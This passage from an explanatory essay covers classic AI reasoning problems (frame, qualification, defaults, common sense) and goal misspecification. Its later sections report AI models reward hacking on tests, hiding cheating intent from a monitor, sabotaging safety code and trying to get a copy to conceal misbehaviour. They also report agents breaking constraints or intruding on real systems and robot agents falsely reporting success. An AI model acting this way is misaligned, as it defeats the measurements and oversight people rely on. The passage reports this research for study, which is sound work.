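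The weights may still be wrong. As described earlier, irrelevant rules lowered some models' scores on simple deductions. Separate tests are needed to find out whether models can pick out what matters in a practical situation and keep track of what has changed.

### Ten facts about a city

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test directly whether a model can judge relevance. The model plays a guide in a city and receives ten facts about it, including that an old café stands on the street, the windows of a distant building are flashing, an apartment block could collapse at any moment, trains are running late, and mimosas are in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to decide which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, and suggest a route. It then has to allow for a closed path near the café and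 a further trip by train to a museum.

A second task concerned symbol grounding, the problem of how symbols get their meaning if a system only connects them to other symbols. Oka described an imaginary object, a "kluben", as warm, soft, elastic and light-absorbing. The model had to imagine a story about it, give it emotions, and explain how its warmth relates to its absorption of light.

Thirteen models or versions of models answered each prompt five times. The prompts were "zero-shot", meaning they contained no worked examples. GPT-4o marked each answer out of 60, with up to 10 points for each of six qualities. For the city, these included choosing relevant information, adapting to the new information and explaining clearly. The table gives the average scores of the better models and of one that failed completely.

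| Model | City (frame problem) | Kluben (symbol grounding) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 48.4 |
| Phi-3 | 28.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 50.2 |
| Phi-1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring the capacity to respond meaningfully to both problems, but the scores are weak evidence for this. The only marker was GPT-4o, itself one of the models tested, and no human checked its marking, as Oka acknowledges. Oka describes the answers of Phi-3 and a compressed version of it as the same in content, yet GPT-4o gave them 28 and 19 points for the city. A nine-point difference between two models may therefore mean very little.

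The tasks are also easier than the problems they stand for. Fodor's problem was finding the few relevant facts among everything one knows, but here the prompt lists only ten facts. The closed path was part of the same prompt, so the model never had to revise a plan it had already given. Without a map, no route was right or wrong. A model can write a charming story about the kluben without connecting the word to anything but other words, which is what the symbol grounding problem is about. Across its five attempts, GPT-4o did not consistently decide whether the flashing windows mattered, and this inconsistency is more informative than the totals.

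### Tracking blocks, crates and trucks

Other tests have definite answers. Each problem describes a small artificial world and lists some actions, and the task is to work out what is true afterwards. In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) used three collections of such problems to compare ordinary prompting with their own method.

In Wu and Liu's method, a language model first extracts the starting state, the list of actions and the question from the text. Each action then gets its own call to the model. The model receives the current state and a description of how actions work in that world, checks whether the action is possible, and writes out the new state of every object. After the last action, the model compares the question with the final state. A separate logic program could track the states, but Wu and Liu use the language model for this too.

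All three models that Wu and Liu tested scored 100% with their method on problems about stacks of blocks, which involved no more than five actions. A harder collection had up to 19 actions. The table shows how often two of the models correctly answered questions about the state of its worlds, first when they were given only the problem and then with the method.

| World | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, step by step | DeepSeek-V3, direct | DeepSeek-V3, step by step |
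|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 74% | 95% | 76% | 82% |
| Driverlog | 80% | 83% | 76% | 88% |
| Mystery | 74% | 86% | 76% | 100% |
| Grippers | 83% | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| Satellite | 67% | 84% | 64% | 78% |
| Spanner | 72% | 94% | 79% | 71% |
| Visitall | 80% | 53% | 73% | 69% |

Tracking the state explicitly usually helped, though GPT-4o mini, the smaller model, often did worse with it than without it. It hurt both models in Visitall, where the starting description lists every connection between locations. Wu and Liu suspect that the models lost track of the important facts in that list. Individual scores are weak evidence because the samples are small. GPT-4o's drop in Visitall, for example, seems to be from 12 right answers out of 15 to 8. Wu and Liu also corrected wrong answers they found in the collection's answer key, but they could not check every problem.

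They sorted the mistakes by comparing them with three classic problems of logic-based AI:

- *Frame problem.* After an action, the model changed the state of an unrelated object, or failed to change the state of a related one.
- *Ramification problem*, the difficulty of working out indirect effects. When someone lifted one block off another and put it on the table, the model sometimes overlooked that the block underneath was now clear.
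- *Qualification problem*, the difficulty of listing everything an action requires. The model ignored stated requirements or invented new ones.

Wu and Liu conclude that the old problems remain serious obstacles for language models. They do not report how often each type of mistake occurred, and the mistakes only loosely resemble the old problems. McCarthy and Hayes could not derive that the telephone was still there because their premises did not imply it. The models in these tests had descriptions of how every action works but still sometimes wrote down the wrong state. Similarly, the difficulty of listing every requirement does not explain why a model ignores one that is in its prompt.

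A closer connection is that both kinds of system have to keep track of what an action leaves unchanged. A successor state axiom lets a logic-based program derive that the front door is still green, and a program that updates only the facts an action changes leaves the stored colour alone. A model that writes out the whole state after each action does not need a programmer to write frame axioms, which takes effort, but it has to copy the colour every time and may copy it wrongly. With 20 facts and 19 actions, it writes 380 facts. If each is independently right 99.9% of the time, the chance that all 380 are right is only about 68%. Rare slips add up in the same way in a long Tower of Hanoi.

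### Dissolved or hidden

One can read these results as showing that learning dissolves the frame problem. GPT-4o answered most questions correctly without being told that driving a truck doesn't move the crates in another depot. Models also don't usually keep deducing irrelevant facts until it is too late to act, as R1D1 did with the bomb. The nearest equivalent is the reasoning model, described earlier, that writes thousands of tokens about a question with a missing number. Fodor's comparison with Hamlet fits this case well because the problem is when to stop thinking, but better training might reduce it.

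On the other reading, learning hides the problem in errors that are harder to find. When a logic-based program lacks a frame axiom, it fails to prove something, and a programmer can search the knowledge base for the gap and fill it. When a language model writes that a crate has moved though nobody touched it, the false statement appears among dozens of true, equally confident ones. No single sentence stored in the model causes the error, and the next attempt may be right. This is R1's kind of failure, a missed or invented side effect, and it is the kind most likely to go unnoticed until someone acts on it.

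Both readings are partly right. Learning removes the need to write frame axioms and most of the need to deliberately ignore irrelevant facts, the two problems that stopped logic-based robots from acting at all. It does not provide a way to know that one has updated every belief that needed it, which is what Fodor asked for. People can't know this either, so a machine's inability to know it doesn't show that the machine is unintelligent. The inability still matters to anyone who has to rely on the machine, because a model's answers, unlike conclusions drawn from Reiter's axioms, come without a proof that they follow.

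The figures from Oka and from Wu and Liu probably understate how well the leading systems of late 2026 avoid such errors, because Oka's models date from early 2025 or before and Wu and Liu tested no reasoning models. Wu and Liu argue that a model which fails in toy worlds is even less likely to succeed in the real one. That is plausible for indirect effects, which are more numerous outside a toy world, but less convincing for keeping track of objects, because a system that acts in the real world does not have to remember or infer everything. The bread robot can open the cupboard to see whether the loaf is still there. But it will look only where it expects a change, and a robot that checks only the battery will still pull the bomb out of the room.

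## Exceptions and common sense

On most Sundays the bread robot is right to stay at home. On the Sunday before Christmas the bakery opens, but the robot still derives "The bakery is shut", and the family goes without bread. Its programmer can add an exception for Christmas, but the bakery might also open for a village fair or after a week of flooding, and nobody can list every such case in advance.

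### The qualification problem

In 1977 McCarthy named this difficulty the qualification problem: nobody can state all the conditions under which an action works or a general rule holds. Turning the key starts a car only if there is fuel in the tank, the battery is connected, and nobody has pushed a potato into the exhaust pipe. The qualification problem differs from the frame problem, which concerns what an action leaves unchanged.

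Suppose a programmer did write down a thousand conditions for a car to start. In classical logic, the program would have to prove all of them, including that no potato is blocking the exhaust pipe, before it could conclude that the car will start. Drivers assume the pipe is clear, without checking, unless they have reason to think otherwise. A logic-based program needs a way to make that assumption and to withdraw it later.

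### Birds, penguins and Nixon

The textbook example is "Birds fly". If a program stores this as a sentence about all birds, and then learns that Tweety is a penguin, that penguins are birds and that no penguin flies, its knowledge base is inconsistent. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, turned such sentences into a special kind of inference rule, called a default:

(prerequisite : justification) / conclusion

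A program that believes the prerequisite may adopt the conclusion, provided that nothing it believes contradicts the justification. For birds, the default is

(x is a bird : x flies) / x flies

| What the program knows | What it can conclude |
|---|---|
| Tweety is a bird | Tweety flies |
| Tweety is a penguin, all penguins are birds, and no penguin flies | Tweety does not fly, because the last fact blocks the default |
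| Tweety is a penguin, all penguins are birds, and penguins *normally* don't fly | Either conclusion, depending on which default it applies |

The last row contains two defaults, and applying either one blocks the other. Reiter called each acceptable set of beliefs an extension, and here there are two. People have no trouble choosing between them. Poole (1985) used an emu called Edna to illustrate that we prefer the more specific default. Emus are a kind of bird, so what we know about emus overrides what we know about birds in general.

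That principle doesn't help when neither group includes the other. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, so Nixon is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) distinguishes bold reasoners, who accept as much as they consistently can, from cautious ones, who accept neither conclusion. But if Quakers tend to be doves, Republicans tend to be hawks, and both doves and hawks are political, then Nixon is political in every extension, even though the arguments for that conclusion contradict each other. The logician John Horty thought such a conclusion acceptable when a mistake would do little harm, but not when it would do serious harm.

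Some defaults have no extension. For example, when a program applies the rule "If nothing contradicts P, conclude not-P", the conclusion contradicts P, so the rule is no longer justified. Similarly, assigning either truth value to the liar sentence implies the opposite value.

Default logic is also harder to compute than classical logic. Before applying the default about birds, a program has to show that it can't prove Tweety doesn't fly, and in first-order logic a search for a proof that doesn't exist may never end. Practical systems therefore use restricted versions. Prolog, for example, treats "not P" as true when its attempt to prove P fails.

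Someone who knows about birds also has to supply facts that the logic lacks. Birds typically have wings, but some non-monotonic logics can't conclude that penguins do. Because penguins are exceptional in not flying, these logics treat them as exceptional in every respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one proposal, which is to ask which properties are causally connected with flight. A program can do that only if its knowledge base includes the relevant biology.

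### MYCIN's prescriptions

An expert system can do very well without such background knowledge, as long as its rules cover the problems it is given. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, had several hundred if-then rules for identifying bacteria and choosing antibiotics. Each rule had a number showing how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion.

MYCIN's developers first evaluated it on blood infections, but the specialists disagreed about the best treatment and may have been biased, since they knew which advice came from the program. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* explains that the next study was blinded for this reason. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) collected prescriptions for ten meningitis cases from MYCIN and nine human prescribers, including a medical student and five infectious disease specialists from the Stanford faculty.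 Eight outside experts then judged each prescription without knowing its origin.

Eight experts judged each prescriber's choices in ten cases, giving 80 judgements per prescriber. They found MYCIN's choices acceptable in 65% of these judgements, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the faculty specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two judgements out of 80, so the study shows that it performed about as well as the specialists, not that it was better. The low scores overall also show how much the experts disagreed.

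McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that MYCIN had no information about what a patient, a doctor or a death is, or about how an illness unfolds over time. For a patient with cholera, he wrote, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The antibiotic would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration long before then. A doctor reading the advice would know to replace the lost fluid, so MYCIN depended on its users' common sense.

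### Writing common sense down

Douglas Lenat wanted to give such programs the common sense they lacked. He joked that a medical program, given a description of a rusty old car, might diagnose measles. In 1984 he started the Cyc project to enter by hand the everyday knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because readers already have it.

In the mid-1980s Lenat estimated that the job would take about 350 person-years. It took well over a thousand, and the knowledge base grew to tens of millions of sentences. Lenat led the work until he died in 2023. Cyc had commercial and government customers, but it never reached the stage he had hoped for, when it would have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. Cycorp, the company that took over the project, published little that outsiders could check, so it is difficult to say how much common sense those sentences captured.

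### Dreyfus on skill

Dreyfus thought that no number of sentences would be enough. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that experts no longer follow the rules they learned as beginners. A learner driver changes gear at a stated speed, while an experienced driver responds to the engine and the road without consulting a rule. They concluded that an expert asked for rules will recall the ones beginners learn, so a program built from those rules will perform like a beginner.

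The Dreyfus brothers had a chess master, Julio Kaplan, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard about once a second. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master. These few games by one player are weak evidence that he didn't need deliberate calculation, and his brain may still have followed rules he was unaware of. MYCIN's scores count against the prediction about expert systems, at least for a narrow task. Machines also don't have to do things the way people do. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion largely by searching enormous numbers of moves.

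Dreyfus was closer to right about where common sense would come from. Neural networks learn skills from examples, without anyone stating the rules that experts supposedly follow.

### McDermott's recantation

Drew McDermott was a more surprising critic because he had worked on the logicist programme himself. His paper *A critique of pure reason* (1987) began with Patrick Hayes's 1978 proposal for an all-out effort to write common-sense knowledge in first-order logic. Hayes had hoped that researchers could study what a program should know separately from how it would use that knowledge. McDermott thought progress had been meagre because very few interesting inferences are deductions. Someone who sees an empty soda cup can infer a plausible explanation of how it came to be empty, but can't deduce it from the cup. If most thinking isn't deduction, researchers can learn little about what a program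 could do with a set of axioms by working out which theorems follow from them.

Two unpublished drafts from McCarthy's files answer him. *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) concedes that the inference about the cup requires more than deduction but maintains that deduction is essential to it. In planning, people similarly do something very like proving that a plan works in a simplified model of the situation, and need other kinds of reasoning to decide whether the model fits. The notes also point out that formal non-monotonic reasoning was less than ten years old and McCarthy's group already had two new solutions to the Yale shooting problem.

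*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986) replies that the question is which inferences deduction *can* usefully carry out. A person who has never studied geometry may see at a glance that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, and geometry can turn that insight into a deduction. This is a good answer to the claim that deduction is irrelevant, but a weaker one to the complaint about slow progress, since the draft says that each such conversion took years of foundational work and often major inventions.

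Among McDermott's published critics, Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with him. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought he had not gone far enough, and compared him to a child who has good reasons to doubt Santa Claus but would rather not accept them. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, likened him to disillusioned Communists and defrocked priests, but found him too reasonable to fit the comparison perfectly.

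The 1986 notes ended by saying that the only way to beat the logicists was to find a much better method that "isn't just logic in disguise". Supporters of neural networks believe they have found one. Belle replies in *On the relevance of logic for AI* that they underestimate logic because they equate it with its classical form. Other logics handle beliefs, time, probabilities and degrees of truth. Logic can also leave unknown probabilities open. For example, "The bakery or the café is open" is useful even if no one knows how likely either is to be open.

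Belle also disputes the view that learning has no use for logic. Programmers can build a logical sentence into the penalty used to train a network. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.9 that the bakery is open and 0.8 that it is shut. Exactly one of these must be true, and if we treat the two outputs as independent, the probability of that is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The added penalty is −log 0.26, or about 1.35. With outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 it would be about 0.2, so training pushes the network towards answers that fit the sentence.

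These examples answer the objection that logic is too rigid, but they don't explain where all the exceptions and probabilities would come from, the problem that took up so much of the Cyc project's effort. Belle accepts that much of this content could be learned from data, and argues for combining logic and learning.

### The Winograd schema challenge

In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test of whether a machine had common sense. It used pairs of sentences modelled on an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd:

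- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

The machine has to say what "it" refers to. Changing one word changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so grammar doesn't determine the answer. Levesque and his colleagues also tried to exclude sentences that a program could solve by counting how often words occur together.

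At the only contest, in 2016, the best program got 58% right, where guessing would have scored about 45%. Three years later, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a language model on about 40,000 similar problems, and it scored about 90% on the standard collection of 273 sentences. Davis, Morgenstern and others, who later wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, did not think that beating the challenge had produced machines with common sense.

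Some of the test's questions can be answered by word association alone. In one pair, a tree has crashed through a roof, and the owner must get "it" repaired in one sentence and removed in the other. People repair roofs and remove trees, so a program can answer both correctly from those associations. In 2018 Paul Trichelair and colleagues judged that about one sentence in seven had a clue of this kind. Scoring each sentence separately can also make a weak program look better than it is. A program that always answers "the trophy" gets half the sentences right but no complete pair. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues reported that, under stricter scoring by pairs, popular language models did no better than chance unless they had trained on similar problems.

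Results on the challenge refuted the expectation that a system would need hand-written knowledge of trophies and suitcases to answer such questions. They did not show how far the ability extends beyond problems like those in the training data.

### Familiar puzzles with a change

According to Belle, the AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati has suggested that language models may seem to reason when they are really retrieving something close to a known answer, because their training text contains many facts together with the conclusions people have drawn from them. If so, a model should do well on a familiar puzzle and badly on one that looks the same but has a different answer.

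One example is an old riddle in which a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy whose father has just died in an accident, saying "he's my son". The solution is that the surgeon is his mother. In 2025 researchers from Israel and New York gave models a version that stated outright that the surgeon was the boy's father, and some still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

The best-known systematic test is GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024. They turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. These changes barely affected the best models but lowered the scores of weaker ones. A harder version added a remark that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190,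 but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Remarks like this lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points for o1-preview, about 32 for GPT-4o, and more than 60 for the weakest model.

Those models are now old, and newer evidence is more mixed. For the 2025 test MATH-Perturb, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues made small changes to 279 hard competition problems so that the usual method no longer worked. The reasoning model o1-mini dropped about 16 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13. Some of the drop is probably because the altered problems were harder, but the models also sometimes used the old method where it no longer applied. The 2026 tax cases described earlier are a clearer example, because four models that did well on the original cases usually kept the original answer after the researchers inserted a contradictory fact.

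Retrieval cannot be the whole explanation, because the PrOntoQA results showed that the reasoning models of 2025 could follow unfamiliar rules when the prompt made clear that they should. The altered puzzles are harder in that nothing in them indicates that the familiar solution no longer applies.

### A robot that should have asked

For a robot, common sense includes noticing when it lacks a fact it needs. In *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters*, Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated ship. A mechanic reports an overheating engine, and the robot has to help find the cause and then fetch a new thermostat. Before it moves, it should make sure it knows what the thermostat looks like and where to find it.

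The robot's usual controller, OntoAgent, works from hand-written knowledge. It checks the conditions listed for each step of a plan against its current records and asks a person if something is missing. Oruganti and colleagues replaced it with each of six language models in turn: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model made five attempts using only its own knowledge and five in which it could look up OntoAgent's procedures in plain English.

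| Result over 30 attempts | Own knowledge | Procedures available |
|---|---|---|
| Acted before checking | 100% | 60% |
| Invented features of the thermostat | 100% | 57% |
| Expressed uncertainty about the diagnosis | 43% | 93% |
| Unsupported claims per attempt | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Chose the right search command | 57% | 93% |
| Completed the task | 47% | 83% |

The procedures made the models sound more cautious without making their claims more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the instructions for fetching an object in 80% of the attempts where they were available, but never followed them. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 improved most. All 15 attempts that began with the wrong search command failed, and in about a quarter of them the model reported success without finding the thermostat.

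These results come from a single scenario, and five attempts by one model at its least random setting are not five independent tests. Acting early was not always harmful, since nearly half of the attempts without procedures ended with the thermostat delivered. More importantly, OntoAgent's developers ran the study, wrote the system's procedures for tasks like this one, and used its behaviour as the standard for the others. They conclude that language models lack a mechanism for monitoring their own knowledge and that further training is unlikely to supply it, but they did not test further training.

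### Where each kind of system breaks

The robot study did not include a problem that OntoAgent had no procedure for, which is where hand-written systems are weakest. If the mechanic had reported a strange smell and no stored sentence mentioned smells, OntoAgent would have had nothing to work from, but any of the six language models could have suggested several causes.

Theorem provers roughly fit the common contrast between programs that stop at the limits of their rules and models that continue fluently past what they have learned, since a prover reports no proof when a premise is missing. Expert systems fit it less well, because they can give answers in cases their rules don't cover. MYCIN would have given its usual sort of advice about cholera, and the bread robot stays at home before Christmas without signalling any uncertainty. A default rule always carries this risk, because it treats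 an exception that nobody entered as one that doesn't exist.

The more useful difference is in how mistakes can be corrected. A programmer can add the missing exception to the robot's knowledge base, just as they could add a missing frame axiom, and the robot will apply it every year. A language model may already associate Christmas with longer opening hours, so nobody has to enter the exception. But having the information doesn't ensure that the model will use it, as with Claude Opus 4.6 and its instructions. Reminding the model this year also doesn't guarantee that it will get the bread next year.

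## Obeying the letter of an order

The bread robot stayed at home on the Sunday before Christmas because its knowledge base lacked a fact. Writers have also imagined a machine that has every fact it needs and no conflicting instructions, yet causes terrible harm by doing exactly what somebody asked for and ignoring everything that the person took for granted.

### The monkey's paw

In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a dried paw grants its owner three wishes. A father wishes for £200. A man from the factory where his son works then comes to tell the parents that the machinery has killed their son and that the company is offering them £200. They wish their son back, and when something knocks at the door in the dark, the father uses the last wish to make it go away.

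The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control and communication in machines and living things, took the story as a warning about automation. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) gives a commercial version, in which the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production. By the time he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier, the factory has made a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, and he goes bankrupt. Wiener wrote that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

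Wiener worried about speed as much as wording. People usually check how things are going and change course, so an incomplete order does little harm, but a fast machine may finish before anyone has checked. In his later book *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride in the first automatic car without a handle for taking control. He also imagined a machine that learns strategy from a war game. It would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the programmer's definition of victory included survival.

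### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) considered how much a wish would have to include to be safe. He imagined a mindless device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. A user in a wheelchair wants it to get his mother out of a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so he has it recognise her from a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, which meets his specification but kills her.

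Suppose, for example, that without the device there is a 1% chance that a neighbour carries her 20 metres to safety and a 0.01% chance that an explosion throws her 100 metres. The device resets 99.9% of the futures with the neighbour, but only half of those with the explosion. That leaves 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 for the neighbour and 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005 for the explosion, so the explosion is now five times as likely as the rescue.

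If the user forbids explosions, his mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. An emergency button, much like Wiener's handle, does not solve the problem either. The device makes it extremely unlikely that he will press the button, and a burning beam that crushes him first would achieve that. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because the user also cares about his mother's health and state of mind, the neighbours, the family dog and much else.

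### A room without dust

The same thing can happen with an ordinary order in logic. Suppose the family wants the bread robot to clean the living room, and the programmer writes the goal as "For every x, if x is dust, then x is not in the living room". A planning program searches for a series of actions after which this sentence is true. Several plans would do:

| Plan | Why the sentence is true afterwards | What the family loses |
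|---|---|---|
| Vacuum the carpet and put the bag outside | The dust is in the bag | Nothing |
| Open the kitchen door and switch on a fan | The dust is in the kitchen | Clean bread |
| Flood the room | The knowledge base classes wet dust as mud | The furniture |
| Demolish the room | There is no living room for dust to be in | Part of the house |

If vacuuming takes forty actions and the fan takes two, a program that prefers short plans will choose the fan. It may be able to prove that dust will land on the bread, but the proof won't affect its choice, because the goal doesn't mention bread. If the programmer added that there must be no dust in the kitchen, the robot would blow it into the bedroom. Adding that nothing else in the house may change would rule out vacuuming too, since it uses electricity and fills the bag. If the goal also requires the room to *stay* free of dust, the best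 plan may be to lock the family out, because people bring in dust.

A planner can only use the actions its programmer has described. A robot whose only actions are "move" and "vacuum" cannot demolish anything, however badly the programmer states the goal. A badly stated goal is more dangerous in a machine that can do more things.

### Three different failures

The failures that people often describe as a machine taking an order too literally have different causes and remedies.

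| Failure | What the robot does about the dust | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | It hears "Could you do something about the dust?" and answers "Yes" | Better interpretation of language |
| A different goal | It can predict that the family would hate a flooded room, but floods it because its goal concerns only dust | A different goal |
| Reward hacking | It sweeps the dust under the rug, because its training rewarded it whenever a camera saw no dust | A better measure, or people checking the result |

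Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. It can occur with the other failures. A robot that learned to sweep dust under the rug might fully understand the family's request, and its training may have left it with a goal nobody chose.

### What language models make of vague requests

Language models have learned from enormous amounts of text in which people leave things out and other people fill them in. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested this by having three models build structures from coloured blocks. Some instructions left out a colour or a number. A speaker might ask for three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" to the left of them. People normally assume that the second stack is blue too. When the speaker did mean that, GPT-5.1 interpreted such instructions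 as intended 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.8%, although nobody had explained the convention to them.

Indirect requests, such as "We're nearly out of bread", are another test. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) found that larger models come closer to people's interpretations, and it cites earlier work in which smaller models often relied on the literal meaning.

The block game also produced a failure opposite to the genie's. A second speaker, Literal Lisa, sometimes left out information that the builder couldn't fill in using the usual assumption. Of her 12 incomplete instructions, only 4 meant what a listener would normally infer. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question lost 5. A builder who asks and then builds correctly gets 5 points. One who guesses, and is right with probability p, gets 20p − 10 on average, so guessing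 is better only if p is above three quarters. The builder should therefore guess with the cooperative speaker but ask with Lisa, because following the usual assumption with her loses an average of about 3 points per incomplete instruction.

In a separate version without questions, the models reported less confidence in structures built from Lisa's incomplete instructions. But in the game they made poor use of that difference. They either asked too many questions regardless of who was speaking or guessed when they should have asked. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) also reports that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

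An omission has more serious consequences when a model is working with computer tools. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, each attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A harness is the software that supplies a model with tools and runs it repeatedly.

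When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks completed fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask a question and nobody replied. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. Agents broke rules while completing tasks, for instance by opening material that the complete version had placed off limits.

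This resembles the wish for £200, which left out the condition that the son should live, but it is weaker evidence of a fault in the agents. Huang and colleagues scored every run against the full set of rules, including undisclosed ones, and a careful human assistant would have broken some of those too. Most people would know that a father wants his son alive, but they couldn't guess every company's rules about files. Huang and colleagues also estimated that answering the agents' questions would let them complete much of the unfinished work but prevent few of the violations. An agent is unlikely to ask about a rule if nothing suggests that the rule exists.

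### Scoring well without doing the work

Reward hacking can occur without any misreading of an instruction. Suppose a model in training is rewarded for making a program pass some tests. Its genuine solutions earn the reward 30% of the time, and a trick that stops the tests from running earns it 90% of the time. If the model tries both, training strengthens the trick more, because the procedure adjusts the parameters according to the score, not the programmer's intent.

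OpenAI saw this in 2016 with a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The AI player learned to steer in circles through a lagoon, hitting the same targets whenever they reappeared, and outscored human players without finishing the race. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a reasoning model being trained on programming tasks had learned to end its program before all the tests ran. A second model could usually catch this by reading the first one's reasoning. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to cheat without writing the intention down.

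A study from Anthropic in November 2025 suggests that the meaning of an instruction affects what a model learns from cheating. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other situations, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

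Cheating has since become common enough to spoil measurements. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On others, it submitted trial solutions containing code that exposed information about the hidden tests.

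| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way a tester counts cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, gets answers to five by cheating and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if the tester discards the cheating attempts. The model is therefore below the 50% mark under the first rule and above it under the other two. METR does not consider any of its three estimates a robust measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do.

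Some of the model's strategies broke the stated rules, which a servant who obeyed the letter of every order would not do. The model instead satisfied the scoring program to the letter. METR's test can't show how much of this habit came from training, and METR thinks the wording of the prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat. OpenAI told METR of incidents outside the tests in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face.

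METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch something worse. It added that a later model with a cleaner record might be more worrying if it had learned to avoid detection. Outside tests alone therefore cannot establish that a model is safe, and METR says that checking would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

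### What the earlier writers predicted

Some readers have concluded that the warnings about genies were mistaken, because language models usually do what people mean. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) makes a narrower claim about three writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI): Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. He agrees that they never expected advanced machines to be unable to understand human values. He argues that they expected trouble both in producing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does and in making a machine pursue what that function favours. He thinks GPT-4 had nearly accomplished the first, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer.

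He has texts to support this. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse has a broom fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and explained that Mickey's objective had left out other things Mickey cared about. As Barnett reads Bensinger's 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care", the machine follows the function its programmers wrote all too faithfully and doesn't care what they meant, although the essay sounds like a warning about disobedience.

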